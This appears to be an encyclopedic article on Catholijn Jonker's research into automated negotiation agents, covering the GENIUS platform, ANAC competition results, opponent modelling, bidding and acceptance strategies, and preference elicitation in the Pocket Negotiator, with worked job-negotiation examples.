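# Catholijn Jonker's research on automated negotiation agents

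## The negotiation problem and the GENIUS platform

Automated negotiation is a branch of artificial intelligence concerned with programs, called agents, that bargain for people or advise them while they bargain. Catholijn Jonker, a Dutch computer scientist with professorships at Delft University of Technology and Leiden University, has worked on it since about 2000. She and Jan Treur published an early negotiation strategy in 2001, and after moving to Delft in 2006 she worked on the subject with Koen Hindriks, Tim Baarslag, Reyhan Aydoğan and others. The Delft group and researchers at Bar-Ilan University in Israel built GENIUS, a Java platform for designing and comparing negotiating agents, and founded the yearly Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC). Jonker sits on the competition's board and chairs its scientific advisory board, according to ANAC (2026).

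Part of the motive for automating negotiation is that people bargain poorly. In *Negotiating Agents*, Jonker, Hindriks and colleagues (2012) quote the negotiation researcher Leigh Thompson's finding that fewer than 4 percent of managers reach win-win outcomes when tested. Even when two people want the same thing on an issue, they fail to notice half the time. Jonker and her co-authors wrote that agents could already strike better deals than people, provided the space of possible deals was well understood.

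### Domains, bids and utility

An agent negotiates on behalf of a person, called the principal, with an opponent, which can be a person or a program. The domain consists of the issues under negotiation and the values each issue can take. *Using the Genius Framework for Running Autonomous Negotiating Parties* (Baarslag, Pasman and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of buying a laptop. The issues are the brand, the hard disk and the monitor, and the hard disk can be 60, 80 or 120 gigabytes. A bid is a proposal that gives every issue a value, such as a Dell with an 80-gigabyte disk and a 17-inch monitor. Both parties know the domain, and it stays fixed while they negotiate.

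What each party normally keeps to itself is its preference profile, which determines how much it likes each bid. The usual measure is utility, a number from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Most of the work described here uses linear additive utility, in which each issue *i* has a weight *wᵢ*, the weights add up to 1, and a function *eᵢ* scores the values of that issue between 0 and 1. The utility of a bid *b* is then

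U(b) = w₁e₁(b₁) + w₂e₂(b₂) + … + wₙeₙ(bₙ).

The formula is convenient because a few weights and scores determine the utility of every possible bid. It also assumes that the issues do not interact, so a buyer's preference for one brand over another has to be the same whatever the disk size.

Under the alternating offers protocol, one party opens with a bid, and the other accepts it, makes a counteroffer or walks away. The parties take turns until one of them accepts or leaves, or the deadline passes. GENIUS measures time from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline. A profile can include a reservation value, which is the utility of the party's best alternative to a deal. A rational party rejects any offer below it. A profile can also include a discount factor *d* between 0 and 1, in which case GENIUS multiplies the utility of any deal by *d* to the power of the elapsed time. With *d* at 0.5, a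 deal worth 0.6 at the start is worth about 0.42 at half-time and 0.3 at the deadline.

An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome is better for one party without being worse for the other. The set of all such outcomes is the Pareto frontier.

### A job negotiation with four outcomes

Suppose an employee and an employer have two yes-or-no issues left to settle: whether the employee gets a higher salary and whether they may work from home. A "yes" gives the issue wholly to the employee, and a "no" gives it wholly to the employer. The employee gives salary a weight of 0.4 and working from home 0.6, while the employer gives them 0.7 and 0.3. Four bids are possible.

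| Higher salary | Working from home | Employee's utility | Employer's utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| no | no | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| yes | no | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 |

Home working without the raise gives the employee a utility of 0.6 and the employer 0.7. The raise without home working gives them 0.4 and 0.3, so it is not Pareto-optimal, because both would do better with the first deal. The other three outcomes are Pareto-optimal, including the two in which one side gets everything, so Pareto optimality alone cannot identify a fair deal. Another common criterion is to choose the outcome with the highest Nash product, which is the two utilities multiplied together and is named after the mathematician John Nash. Here that outcome is home working without the raise, with a product of 0.42.

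Two sensible people could still end up with the worse compromise. An employee who believes the employer cares most about office presence might offer to come in every day in return for the raise, and an employer who feared losing both issues might agree. Knowing the employer's actual priorities would have stopped them, but those are in the employer's profile, which the employee cannot see.

### Why the group turned to simulation

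The standard approach to such a situation in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, is to compute an equilibrium, a strategy for each party such that neither could do better by changing its own strategy alone. This requires knowing what every outcome is worth to both sides, or at least how probable each possible profile is. A negotiating agent usually knows neither, and its best move can depend on the missing information. If the employer's weights were instead 0.3 for salary and 0.7 for home working, the raise without home working would give the parties 0.4 and 0.7. Its Nash product of 0.28 would be the highest of the four, so a deal that both sides should avoid under the employer's actual weights would become the best compromise.

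The other obstacle is the number of possible bids, which is the product of the number of values for each issue. Ten issues with five values each already make 9,765,625 bids, and a strategy has to cover sequences of bids. Jonker and her co-authors give incomplete information about opponents and complex domains with many issues as the reasons why purely analytic methods can't be applied directly to designing efficient agents. Designers instead use heuristics, which are rules for bidding and accepting that seem reasonable but that nobody has proved optimal.

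In *GENIUS*, their paper on the platform, Lin, Kraus, Jonker and their Delft and Bar-Ilan colleagues (2012) point out that it is usually hard to predict how a heuristic agent will behave across varied circumstances, so its designer has to run it many times and judge it by the results. They also object that most earlier simulation studies used a single domain, such as car hire or the price of one product. A strategy may do well in such a study because of some peculiarity of the domain.

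### How GENIUS works

GENIUS (General Environment for Negotiation with Intelligent multi-purpose Usage Simulation) supplies everything in a simulated negotiation except the strategy. A designer starts from a skeleton program and essentially writes two procedures, one to receive the opponent's proposal and one to choose a reply. The agent can query the platform for the list of issues, the utility of any bid under its own profile, and the time left.

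The platform keeps repositories of domains and agents, so a newcomer can immediately test an agent against other people's work. At the time of the 2012 paper, it held seven domains, each with at least two preference profiles, and six negotiation strategies, including the one Jonker and Treur published in 2001. The domains had between three and ten issues, and the largest, taken from a textbook by Howard Raiffa, had more than seven million possible agreements.

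A separate protocol layer enforces the rules of the exchange. If an agent makes an illegal move or crashes in a two-party session, the session ends, the offender gets its reservation value and the opponent gets the utility of the last offer. The researcher can set the deadline in seconds or in rounds. Long computation reduces the number of bids an agent can make only when the deadline is in seconds.

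The tournament runner matches chosen agents against one another in chosen domains and logs each session. People can also take part through a screen that shows the bids so far and their own preference profile.

Because the researcher assigned both profiles, the analysis tools can plot every possible bid by its utility to each side, draw the Pareto frontier, and mark points such as the highest Nash product. The agents see none of this while they negotiate. The tools also classify single moves. Suppose the employee in the job example first asks for home working alone and then, meaning to be flexible, asks for the raise alone. The employee's utility falls from 0.6 to 0.4, which looks like a concession, but the employer's also falls, from 0.7 to 0.3. Lin and co-authors call such a step "unfortunate", and a designer who sees many of them in a plot knows what to fix.

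### Tests with student designers

To test whether GENIUS helps people build better agents, Lin and colleagues had 65 computer science students each design one. The first experiment tested the analysis tools with 51 undergraduates. The students started without the tools. They received a job-interview domain with 1,296 possible agreements and three sample agents, and were told to build an agent that could negotiate in several domains. After a tournament in which each agent played 102 negotiations, the students received the tools and had several days to revise their agents. The revised agents then played one another.

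Average scores rose from 517 to 525 in the employer's role and from 490 to 505 in the candidate's. Both differences were statistically significant but small. Employers could score from 170 to 620, so their 8-point gain was less than 2 percent of the range. The students rated the tools' helpfulness at 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7.

The researchers then ran the revised agents in a domain the students had never seen, a negotiation between Britain and Zimbabwe over a tobacco treaty. There, 32.3% of negotiations ended in full agreement, compared with 64.4% in the familiar domain. Lin and colleagues concluded that the tools alone were not enough to produce agents that work across domains.

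In the second experiment, 14 graduate students first designed agents using only the job domain as an example. They then received the treaty domain as a second example and revised their agents, still without the analysis tools. Both versions were tested in a third domain the students had not seen, a class project with 15,625 possible agreements. The original agents reached agreement in 66.5% of negotiations and the revised agents in 76.8%. Average utility rose in both roles, but the rise was statistically significant in only one.

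This is better evidence for the repositories than the first experiment is for the analysis tools, since the improvement carried over to a new domain. But both experiments compare the same students' agents before and after revision, with no group that revised its agents without help. Several extra days of work and the experience of one tournament might have produced some of the gain. Half of the graduates also received logs of their agents' matches along with the new domain, and some of them reported finding obvious bugs in the logs, or an agent so unyielding that negotiations collapsed. The revised agents also played only against one another. If many designers made their agents more willing to compromise, the agreement rate would rise even if no agent got better at finding good deals.

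The treaty domain also seems to have been hard in itself. Even the revised agents in the second experiment, whose designers had studied the domain, reached agreement in only 50.5% of their negotiations in it. So unfamiliarity probably explains only part of the drop from 64.4% to 32.3% among the undergraduates.

### ANAC and what its rankings measure

Designers have more at stake in a competition than in a course exercise. The GENIUS paper dates the first competition to May 2011 in its introduction and to May 2010 further on. The earlier date is right, because the organisers, Baarslag, Hindriks and colleagues, write in *The first automated negotiating agents competition (ANAC 2010)* that they held it alongside the main 2010 conference on autonomous agents. Seven teams from five universities entered, and the organisers chose three domains, with 180, 576 and 188,160 possible bids.

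In the basic format, all agents play one another in all the domains, and the organisers rank them by the average utility they obtain for themselves. This average depends on which other agents enter. In the job example, an employee agent that always insists on both the raise and home working gets 1 from an employer that gives in and 0, for no deal, from one that does not. A rival that always proposes home working without the raise, and always gets it, averages 0.6. The first agent ranks higher than this rival only if more than 60 percent of the employers give in.

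The choice of domains matters as much. The first winner, Agent K from the Nagoya Institute of Technology, came first only in the largest of the three domains, where two friends plan a holiday. Nozomi and Yushu each came first in one of the other two. Most entrants struggled with the holiday domain because it was too large for an agent to list every bid, a shortcut many of the student agents had also relied on.

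An agent's ranking also depends on how success is measured. The 2017 competition, which still ran on GENIUS, put three agents in each negotiation and gave separate prizes for an agent's own utility and for the product of all parties' utilities. PonPokoAgent won the prize for own utility with an average of 0.75, and ParsCat2 won the other with an average product of 0.509, but neither reached the final of the other's category (Aydoğan, Fujita and colleagues, 2021, *ANAC 2017*). Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues (2013) similarly found in *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* that the most adaptive strategies in the 2011 competition held up well against different opponents but did not necessarily win. A high rank is good evidence that an agent suits one year's opponents, domains and scoring rule, but weaker evidence about any other setting.

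ANAC has since moved to another platform, NegMAS, where designers write their agents in Python. The 2025 edition had two leagues and drew 142 researchers in 42 teams (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026, *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*). In the Automated Negotiation League, one agent negotiated with several opponents in turn, and its reward depended on the combination of deals. In one scenario, a job hunter bargains with a series of employers over salary and office days, and only the best deal counts. If the agent already has an offer worth 0.6, a second one worth 0.4 adds nothing, so it has to weigh each bid against negotiations that have not yet begun. In the Supply Chain Management League, agents ran simulated factories, negotiated with suppliers and customers at the same time, and competed on accumulated profit. The winners in this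 league relied more on rules made for that market than on elaborate models of their opponents, whereas GENIUS was meant to encourage all-purpose negotiators. In a pilot event, conference participants negotiated against agents in 1,456 sessions.

The 2026 edition, which ended in Bremen in August, kept both leagues and brought back the Human-Agent Negotiation League. Earlier editions of that league, up to 2022, used a Java platform called IAGO. According to ANAC's *Call for Submissions* for the human-agent league, all three leagues used NegMAS in 2026. The human-agent league ranks agents mainly by the utility they achieve against human subjects. In October, ANAC (2026) announced plans for a fourth league in 2027, in which an agent and a person form one team against a third party.

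The Automated Negotiation League returned in 2026 to two agents negotiating a single deal, but with an unusual scoring rule. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026) describes a score with two parts. The first is the agent's advantage, which is its utility from the deal minus its reservation value, divided by the most it could have gained. The second is a share of one extra point for misleading the opponent. Each agent submits an estimate of the other's utility function, and the organisers measure how well the estimated ranking of outcomes matches the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two agents split the point in proportion to these accuracies, so an agent gains by estimating its opponent's preferences accurately and by making its own hard to estimate.

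Suppose that the employee and the employer, both with reservation values of 0, agree on home working without the raise. This deal gives the employee an advantage of 0.6 and the employer an advantage of 0.7. The employee has correctly ranked the four outcomes by the employer's preferences, for an accuracy of 1. The employer wrongly believes that the employee cares more about salary, and so orders one of the six pairs of outcomes incorrectly, for an accuracy of 5/6. The employee therefore receives 6/11 of the extra point and the employer 5/11. Each ends with a total of about 1.15, and the employer's lead shrinks from 0.1 to less than 0.01.

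## How an agent models its opponent, bids and accepts

At every turn, a negotiating agent has to accept the opponent's latest bid or make a counteroffer. Jonker's group divides the program that makes this decision into three parts. The bidding strategy generates the next bid, the opponent model estimates how much the opponent would like a given bid, and the acceptance condition determines whether the agent accepts the opponent's bid. The design is called the BOA architecture, after the initials of bidding, opponent and acceptance.

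*Decoupling Negotiating Agents to Explore the Space of Negotiation Strategies*, which Jonker co-wrote with Baarslag, Hindriks and others, describes how an agent's opponent model, bidding strategy and acceptance condition work together. When a bid arrives, the agent first updates its opponent model. It then uses its bidding strategy to collect possible counteroffers that are worth about the same to it, and uses the model to pick one, usually the one it expects the opponent to like best. Finally, it applies its acceptance condition to decide whether to accept the opponent's offer or send the counteroffer. The agent prepares a counteroffer before deciding, even though it discards it if it accepts, because many acceptance conditions depend on what the agent would otherwise have proposed.

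Researchers divide the agent this way because a tournament score measures only its overall performance. An agent may estimate its opponent's preferences very well and still score badly because it concedes too fast. Putting different models into an otherwise identical agent shows what each model contributes.

### Learning preferences by Bayesian updating

ABMP, the strategy that Jonker and Treur published in 2001, did not model the opponent's preferences and based its concessions only on the agent's own utility. Hindriks and Tykhonov's *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning* (2008) showed how an agent could learn those preferences within a single negotiation. This is hard because a negotiation typically lasts only about 5 to 30 moves, and each bid reveals little. Their method therefore makes two strong assumptions: the opponent's utility is linear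 additive, and the opponent opens with its best bid and then concedes over time.

The agent starts with a list of hypotheses about the opponent's preference profile and gives each a probability. For every bid *b* it receives, it calculates the utility *u′* that a conceding opponent should be asking for by then. It compares this with *u(b|h)*, the utility that the bid would have for the opponent if hypothesis *h* were true. The closer the two numbers are, the better the hypothesis explains the bid:

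P(b|h) is proportional to exp(−(u(b|h) − u′)² / 2σ²).

This is the bell-shaped normal curve, whose spread σ reflects how closely the agent expects the opponent to follow the assumed concessions. By Bayes' rule, the agent then multiplies each hypothesis's old probability by P(b|h) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

In the job example, suppose the employee's agent knows that the employer would like to refuse both requests but does not know which refusal matters more. The "salary" hypothesis gives the employer weights of 0.7 for salary and 0.3 for home working, and the "home" hypothesis reverses them. The agent starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of 50%. The employer now offers home working without the raise, which is worth 0.7 to it under the salary hypothesis and 0.3 under the home hypothesis. Hindriks and Tykhonov assume that the opponent's target starts at 1 and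 falls by 0.05 per round, so after four rounds the offer is expected to be worth 0.8 to the employer. With a spread of 0.2, chosen here for illustration, the formula gives 0.88 for the salary hypothesis and 0.04 for the home hypothesis, which raises the probability of the salary hypothesis to about 95%.

The conclusion depends on the assumption about concessions. Suppose the employer does care most about salary but repeats this offer every round. The expected utility keeps falling, to 0.5 after ten rounds and 0.2 after sixteen. Once it drops below 0.5, the repeated bid fits the home hypothesis better. After the sixteenth round the two hypotheses are equally probable again, and one more repetition lowers the probability of the salary hypothesis to about 3%. The employer's preferences have not changed, but the agent has mistaken stubbornness for a concession on the issue the employer values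 most. It may now offer to give up home working in return for the raise, which is the worse compromise for both.

The full method treats every ranking of the issues as a hypothesis about their weights. It also includes different shapes for the scores within an issue. For example, a buyer's score might fall steadily as the price rises, while the score for a quantity might peak in the middle. The agent can approximate a more complicated shape by averaging over several simple ones.

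The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable, since ten issues alone have 3,628,800 possible rankings. Hindriks and Tykhonov therefore designed a scalable version that updates each weight and each scoring function separately, using its current estimates for the rest. An error in one estimate can then affect the others.

They tested the method against two alternatives, ABMP and the Trade-off strategy, which uses public knowledge of the domain to make bids resembling the opponent's. In a domain with 810,000 outcomes, all three played a dealer against the same buyer. The Bayesian agent reached a deal worth 0.83 to itself and 0.76 to the buyer, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for Trade-off and 0.64 and 0.56 for ABMP. ABMP conceded almost equally on all issues, so it did not trade concessions on issues that mattered little to it for gains on those that mattered more. In a domain with more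 than seven million outcomes, the scalable Bayesian agents performed about as well as Trade-off, though the one without prior domain knowledge made some large moves that hurt both sides.

### Counting how often values recur

Frequency models use simpler evidence and need no estimate of how much the opponent should have conceded by a particular round. If an opponent keeps asking for the same value, the model gives that value a high score. If the opponent rarely changes its position on an issue, the model gives the issue a high weight. Suppose the employer alternates between refusing both requests and offering only home working. Its position on salary never changes, so a frequency model gives salary a higher weight than home working.

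This assumption can also fail, since an opponent may hold firm on a minor issue as a tactic, or change its position on an important one because several values are almost equally good. But it is weaker than assuming a fixed schedule of concessions, and counting takes very little computation.

Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, again including Jonker, compared models of both kinds in *Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation*. They took the models from competition agents and put each into the same bidding strategies. For comparison, they also ran the strategies with no model and with perfect knowledge of the opponent's preferences. The tests covered eight opponents and seven domains, totalling 17,920 negotiations. Some negotiations had a three-minute deadline, while others had a limit on rounds instead, so that slow calculations did not put the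 agent at a disadvantage.

| Opponent model | Average utility, timed | Average utility, by rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | 0.7285 | 0.7235 |
| HardHeaded (frequency) | 0.7260 | 0.7196 |
| Smith (frequency) | 0.7156 | 0.7199 |
| IAMhaggler (Bayesian) | 0.7178 | 0.7111 |
| Scalable Bayesian | 0.7077 | 0.7124 |
| None | 0.7125 | 0.7050 |

Under the time limit, agents did worse with the scalable Bayesian model than with no model, partly because it was slow. Agents using it exchanged about a third fewer bids than agents without a model. Smith's frequency model was similarly slow and did much better when the researchers removed the time pressure. Speed does not fully explain the Bayesian models' results, since the best frequency models also beat them in tests limited by rounds instead of time. The comparison left out the original Bayesian method, which could not handle domains with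 more than about 1,000 bids.

Perfect knowledge of the opponent's preferences raised average utility by only 0.016 in the timed tests, and HardHeaded's model achieved about five-sixths of that gain. The gain varied widely between settings. In the largest domain, the holiday domain from the first ANAC, perfect knowledge raised utility by 0.041, while in three small domains models brought no significant gain. A model also helped more when most bids lay far from the Pareto frontier, because an agent without one was then more likely to propose an inefficient bid.

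The benefit of a model also depended on the opponent. A model made almost no difference against agents that conceded readily, but HardHeaded's model added 0.05 against Gahboninho, a tough competitor, and 0.04 against IAMcrazyHaggler, which chooses its bids at random. Both Bayesian models made the result against IAMcrazyHaggler slightly worse. A random bidder does not follow a schedule of concessions, so the Bayesian estimates are inaccurate. A frequency model estimates that the opponent likes all the bids it has made about equally, which is correct in this case.

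These results concern the quality of the deals rather than the accuracy of the predictions. A model can misjudge many bids and still pick out the right one. *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2016) surveys the field and gives guidelines for choosing a measure of success for each type of model.

### Conceding by the clock or in response to the opponent

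In the simplest bidding strategies, the agent concedes as time passes. A common rule is to ask for a utility of 1 − t^(1/e), where *t* is the fraction of the time elapsed and *e* controls how fast the agent concedes. At half-time, an agent asks for 0.97 if *e* = 0.2, 0.5 if *e* = 1, and 0.29 if *e* = 2.

Jonker and colleagues see two weaknesses in such a rule. Lowering one's own utility does not necessarily raise the opponent's, so the concession may be wasted, and an opponent that recognises the pattern can wait for better offers. Their alternative, the mirroring strategy, uses the opponent model to work out how each move affects both parties, and distinguishes six kinds of move.

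| Move | Utility to the party making it | Utility to the other party |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | about the same | about the same |
| Nice | about the same | rises |
| Concession | falls | rises |
| Selfish | rises | falls |
| Fortunate | rises | rises |
| Unfortunate | falls | falls |

The agent first copies the opponent's move with the roles reversed. It answers a concession with a concession of similar size and a selfish move with a selfish one, so the opponent gains nothing by hardening its position. Copying alone would be foolish after an unfortunate move, because both parties would have made things worse. The agent therefore adds a nice move, looking for a bid worth the same to itself but as much as possible to the opponent. After an unfortunate move, the two steps usually amount to a concession. Jonker and colleagues consider this reasonable, since the opponent was probably trying to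 concede and had misjudged what the agent wanted.

If both agents kept the gain from the added step for themselves, each would classify the other's bids as selfish and make selfish bids in return, and they might never agree. If an agent instead gave up some of its own utility in the added step, an opponent could exploit it.

In the job example, suppose the employee opens by asking for both benefits, the employer refuses both, and the employer then offers home working. This offer lowers the employer's utility by 0.3 and raises the employee's by 0.6. A matching concession would lower the employee's utility from 1 to 0.7 and raise the employer's from 0 to 0.6. No bid has exactly these utilities. The closest is home working without the raise, which gives the employee 0.6 and the employer 0.7. The employer has already offered this, so the two sides agree.

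If the employee's agent wrongly estimates that home working matters most to the employer, it calculates that the same offer is a concession of 0.7. The raise without home working is now the closest match to a concession of that size, so the agent would propose a deal that is worse for both parties than the one it has just received.

Jonker and colleagues support the strategy with arguments about how it should behave, but report no tournament results for it. The group's competition agent Nice Tit for Tat, which is also built on reciprocity, provides some indirect evidence. The agent came seventh out of eight when Baarslag and colleagues re-ran the 2011 competition for their study of the BOA architecture, with an average utility of 0.676 against 0.757 for the winner, HardHeaded. Reciprocity may discourage exploitation without earning the highest score against tough opponents.

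### Deciding when to accept

A sensible acceptance condition, such as accepting any offer at least as good as the agent's own next bid, can still protect the employee in the last example. The offer on the table is worth 0.6 to the employee and the planned counteroffer only 0.4, so the agent would take the offer despite its mistaken model.

An agent that accepts early may miss a better offer, while one that waits too long may end up with no deal. Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2013), in *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation*, express this trade-off as a product. If ending without a deal is worth 0, an agent's average utility equals the share of negotiations that end in agreement multiplied by the average utility of those agreements.

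Jonker and her colleagues tested 102 acceptance conditions with the bidding strategies of three leading agents from the 2010 competition. They ran each condition through 2,520 negotiations in four domains. The table shows some of the results.

| The agent accepts… | Agreements | Utility when agreed | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| any offer worth at least 0.9 | 36% | 0.952 | 0.343 |
| any offer worth at least 0.55 | 92% | 0.671 | 0.619 |
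| any offer after 95% of the time | 100% | 0.648 | 0.648 |
| an offer at least as good as its own next bid | 81% | 0.843 | 0.683 |
| the same, with some leeway | 89% | 0.830 | 0.737 |
| by a combined rule that changes near the deadline | 100% | 0.764 | 0.762 |

A fixed acceptance threshold works badly because the right level depends on the domain. A threshold of 0.55 gave the best average result, but in a shopping domain with many good deals for both sides, the best threshold was between 0.7 and 0.8. Comparing the offer with the agent's next bid adapts better to the domain, but it still relies on someone conceding before the deadline, which does not always happen. ABMP used a similar rule, accepting when an offer came within 0.02 of its own previous bid.

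Until 98% of the time has passed, the combined rule accepts an offer only if it is at least as good for the agent as the agent's own next bid. After that, it also accepts an offer that matches the best one received over a period equal to the time remaining. With three seconds left, for instance, the agent accepts an offer as good as the best of the previous three seconds, because waiting is unlikely to bring anything better.

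This raised the average by about 12% over the plain comparison with the next bid, but by only about 3% over the version with leeway. The experiment also favoured rules that ensure a deal, because the researchers had removed the opponents' ability to accept, so the agent under test had to accept an offer or get nothing. None of the domains had a discount factor, so waiting until the last seconds did not reduce the value of a deal. Where delay does reduce it, the best rule might accept much earlier.

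### Recombining parts of existing agents

Separating the parts let the group look for better combinations. Baarslag and colleagues rebuilt agents from the first three competitions with interchangeable parts and checked that the rebuilt versions performed much like the originals; average utility changed by at most 0.015. Some agents could not be fully separated. In CUHKAgent, the 2012 winner, bidding and acceptance shared so many variables that the researchers could extract only the bidding strategy.

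They then combined the bidding strategies of 19 agents with three opponent models and 15 acceptance conditions, and tested the combinations against the eight agents of the 2012 competition. To save time, they ran all the acceptance conditions side by side in each negotiation and noted when each would have accepted. This works because two agents that differ only in their acceptance condition make identical bids until one of them accepts. Changing the opponent model or the bidding strategy changes the bids, so those combinations needed separate runs.

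Baarslag and colleagues found a better combination for 16 of the 19 agents. IAMcrazyHaggler gained 0.19 in utility and rose from twelfth place to fourth, and HardHeaded gained 0.13 and rose from ninth to third. Some gains were tiny, such as 0.001 for CUHKAgent across all six domains. Twelve of the 16 improved agents did best with an acceptance condition that predicts the opponent's future bids and accepts when waiting no longer seems worthwhile. The best opponent model varied more. Seven agents did best with IAMhaggler's Bayesian model and only two with Smith's frequency model, so the earlier ranking of models does not hold for every bidding strategy. Because the researchers picked the best of many combinations on the same domains and opponents, part of the improvement may be specific to those tests.

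In a related 2014 study, Baarslag, Alexander Dirkzwager, Hindriks and Jonker used recombined agents to measure how much each part contributes to the result. The bidding strategy had by far the largest effect. The choice of opponent model mattered much less, which fits the small average gain from even perfect knowledge of the opponent. A good model helps the agent choose among bids it values equally, but the bidding strategy determines how much value the agent gives up.

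### Strategies found by machine

People still do most of the design when they try only a few dozen combinations. In 2020, Bram Renting, Holger Hoos and Jonker defined a range of possible strategies by building an agent with many adjustable settings for bidding and accepting. They then used automated algorithm configuration to search for settings that worked well on a training set of opponents and domains. In a tournament modelled on ANAC, the agent scored 5.1% higher than the next best.

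In 2024, Renting, Thomas Moerland, Hoos and Jonker trained an agent by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn a reward. A standard neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so it does not easily suit domains with different numbers of issues, such as three in one and ten in another. The researchers represented each negotiation as a graph and used a network designed for graphs, so the same agent could negotiate in domains it had not encountered in training. A single learned policy chose the bids and decided when to accept, tasks that the BOA architecture gives to separate parts.

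ChargingBoul, a competition agent described in a 2025 paper, still uses the older design of a bidding strategy, an opponent model and an acceptance condition. It classifies opponents by their bidding patterns and adjusts its own bids accordingly. Machine learning has automated some of the strategy design, but a learned strategy still depends on the opponents used in training, and someone still has to supply the utility function that determines its reward.

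## How an agent learns what its user wants

In the tournaments and simulations, researchers gave every agent a complete utility function. A real user would have to provide one, and Jonker's group doubts that people can simply report it. Jonker and colleagues argued in 2012 that people facing a new decision do not yet have stable and consistent preferences. People construct their preferences when asked about them, and the result depends partly on which alternatives they see and how the information is presented. Preference elicitation, the process of finding out what the user wants, can therefore change the preferences it is supposed to measure.

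In *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation* (2012), Pommeranz, Broekens, Jonker and colleagues review evidence that people's preferences depend on how they are asked. People may prefer a different option when a choice is presented as a loss instead of a gain. They also give the most important attribute more weight when they choose between two options than when they adjust one option to match the other. An employee who cares most about salary may thus give it more weight when choosing between two contracts than when working out how much extra pay would make up for a daily commute.

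Users also find it hard to state their preferences as precisely as a utility function requires. Most people know they would like more holiday, but few could say that they like 30 days 2.5 times as much as 28.

### Design guidelines from user studies

Pommeranz and her co-authors ran three studies to find out how people would like to enter their preferences. In the first, participants rated holidays, sorted them, or expressed how they felt about them (affective feedback). They did the same for single attributes, such as a beach. They liked the methods that demanded little thought, but when a method let them express more, how much effort it seemed to take did not predict how much they liked it.

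In the second study, how much detail people were willing to give depended on how familiar they were with an item and what they thought of it. They preferred to add detail through affective feedback rather than a finer rating scale. In the third study, participants tried four prototypes, each designed for a different way of processing information, and then joined a design session. They found it helpful to explore how their interests, their preferences and the possible outcomes were connected.

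The group drew four guidelines from this work. Motivated users should be able to give more detail, and affective feedback is a useful way to do so. Interests, preferences and outcomes should appear together, so that users immediately see how a change in one affects the others. The system should suggest default preferences based on the interests a user selects, and let the user adjust them. A 2012 prototype followed the last two guidelines with three panels side by side. The user chose interests in the first, the system filled in suggested preferences in the second, and the third showed hypothetical offers that changed with every adjustment.

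Defaults save effort, but they can bias users' answers if people construct their preferences while answering. Pommeranz and colleagues list anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on one piece of information, among the effects that shape preferences. A user who keeps a suggested value may agree with it or may be anchored to it.

That people like a method is also weak evidence that it produces an accurate profile. Pommeranz and colleagues cite an experiment in which users who had to make explicit trade-offs between attributes thought the system was less accurate, but note that their decisions were not necessarily worse.

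### From interests to utilities

The Pocket Negotiator, the group's main attempt to put these ideas into practice, advises a human negotiator and leaves the decisions to that person. In the application for the grant that funded it, *The Pocket Negotiator, synergy between man and machine* (2007), Jonker argued that complete automation was impossible because understanding what is at stake takes too much general knowledge and people are not always aware of their own interests.

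In their 2012 article, Jonker and her colleagues divide the work between the person and the machine. The person interprets the situation, handles the conversation and its emotions, and notices new connections, such as an issue nobody had thought to raise. The machine searches the many possible bids and keeps track of the opponent's interests, both of which people find hard.

Jonker, Aydoğan and colleagues (2017), in *An Introduction to the Pocket Negotiator*, describe how the system turns a user's interests into a utility function. The user first sets sliders to show how much each interest, such as family life or wealth, matters. For each interest, the user then ticks the issues it affects and sets a second row of sliders to show their relative importance. Family life, for example, can affect salary, because children cost money, and home working, because being at home makes the school run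 easier.

The system calculates the weight of an issue by adding up the contributions of all the interests:

w′ᵢ = Σₙ wₙ × w(n, i),

where *wₙ* is the weight of interest *n* and *w(n, i)* is the weight of issue *i* within that interest. Suppose that the employee in the job example cares about family life and wealth.

| Interest | Weight | Share for salary | Share for home working | Adds to salary | Adds to home working |
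|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family life | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.175 | 0.525 |
| Wealth | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.075 |
| Total | 1 | | | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The totals match the employee's weights in the original example.

A user's interests can also conflict over which value of an issue is best. Part-time work might be better for family life, and full-time work better for wealth. If family life contributes 0.2 to the weight of working hours and wealth contributes 0.1, the system gives part-time work a score of two-thirds and full-time work one-third. Jonker and colleagues prove that the resulting linear additive function gives every bid the same utility as the original calculation based on interests. The Pocket Negotiator can therefore use bidding strategies from GENIUS with only small changes.

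The proof concerns the conversion, but the numbers that go into it are less certain. Users set the sliders to show relative importance, and the system treats the positions as exact quantities. Jonker and colleagues point out that this preserves the user's rankings, but the same rankings can lead to opposite results. Suppose the sliders are at 0.6 for family life and 0.4 for wealth. Within family life, salary gets 0.4 and home working 0.6, while within wealth, salary gets 0.9 and home working 0.1. The rankings are the same as before, since family life still matters more than wealth, home working still matters more for family life, and salary still matters more for wealth. But salary now has an overall weight of 0.6 and home working 0.4.

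If the employee's real weights are still 0.4 and 0.6, this swap makes the agent prefer the wrong compromise. It now values the raise alone at 0.6 and home working alone at 0.4, so it prefers the raise, which is worse for both sides (0.4 for the employee and 0.3 for the employer, instead of 0.6 and 0.7). Comparing the employer's offer with the agent's own next bid doesn't reveal the mistake, because the agent evaluates both with the wrong utilities for the employee.

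The system also depends on experts to prepare each domain by specifying the typical interests and issues, and how well each option for an issue serves each interest. By 2017, the developers had validated the link between interests and utilities in two domains, job contracts and real estate. Jonker and colleagues acknowledge that the program for creating new domains is not yet suitable for laypeople.

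### Asking during the negotiation

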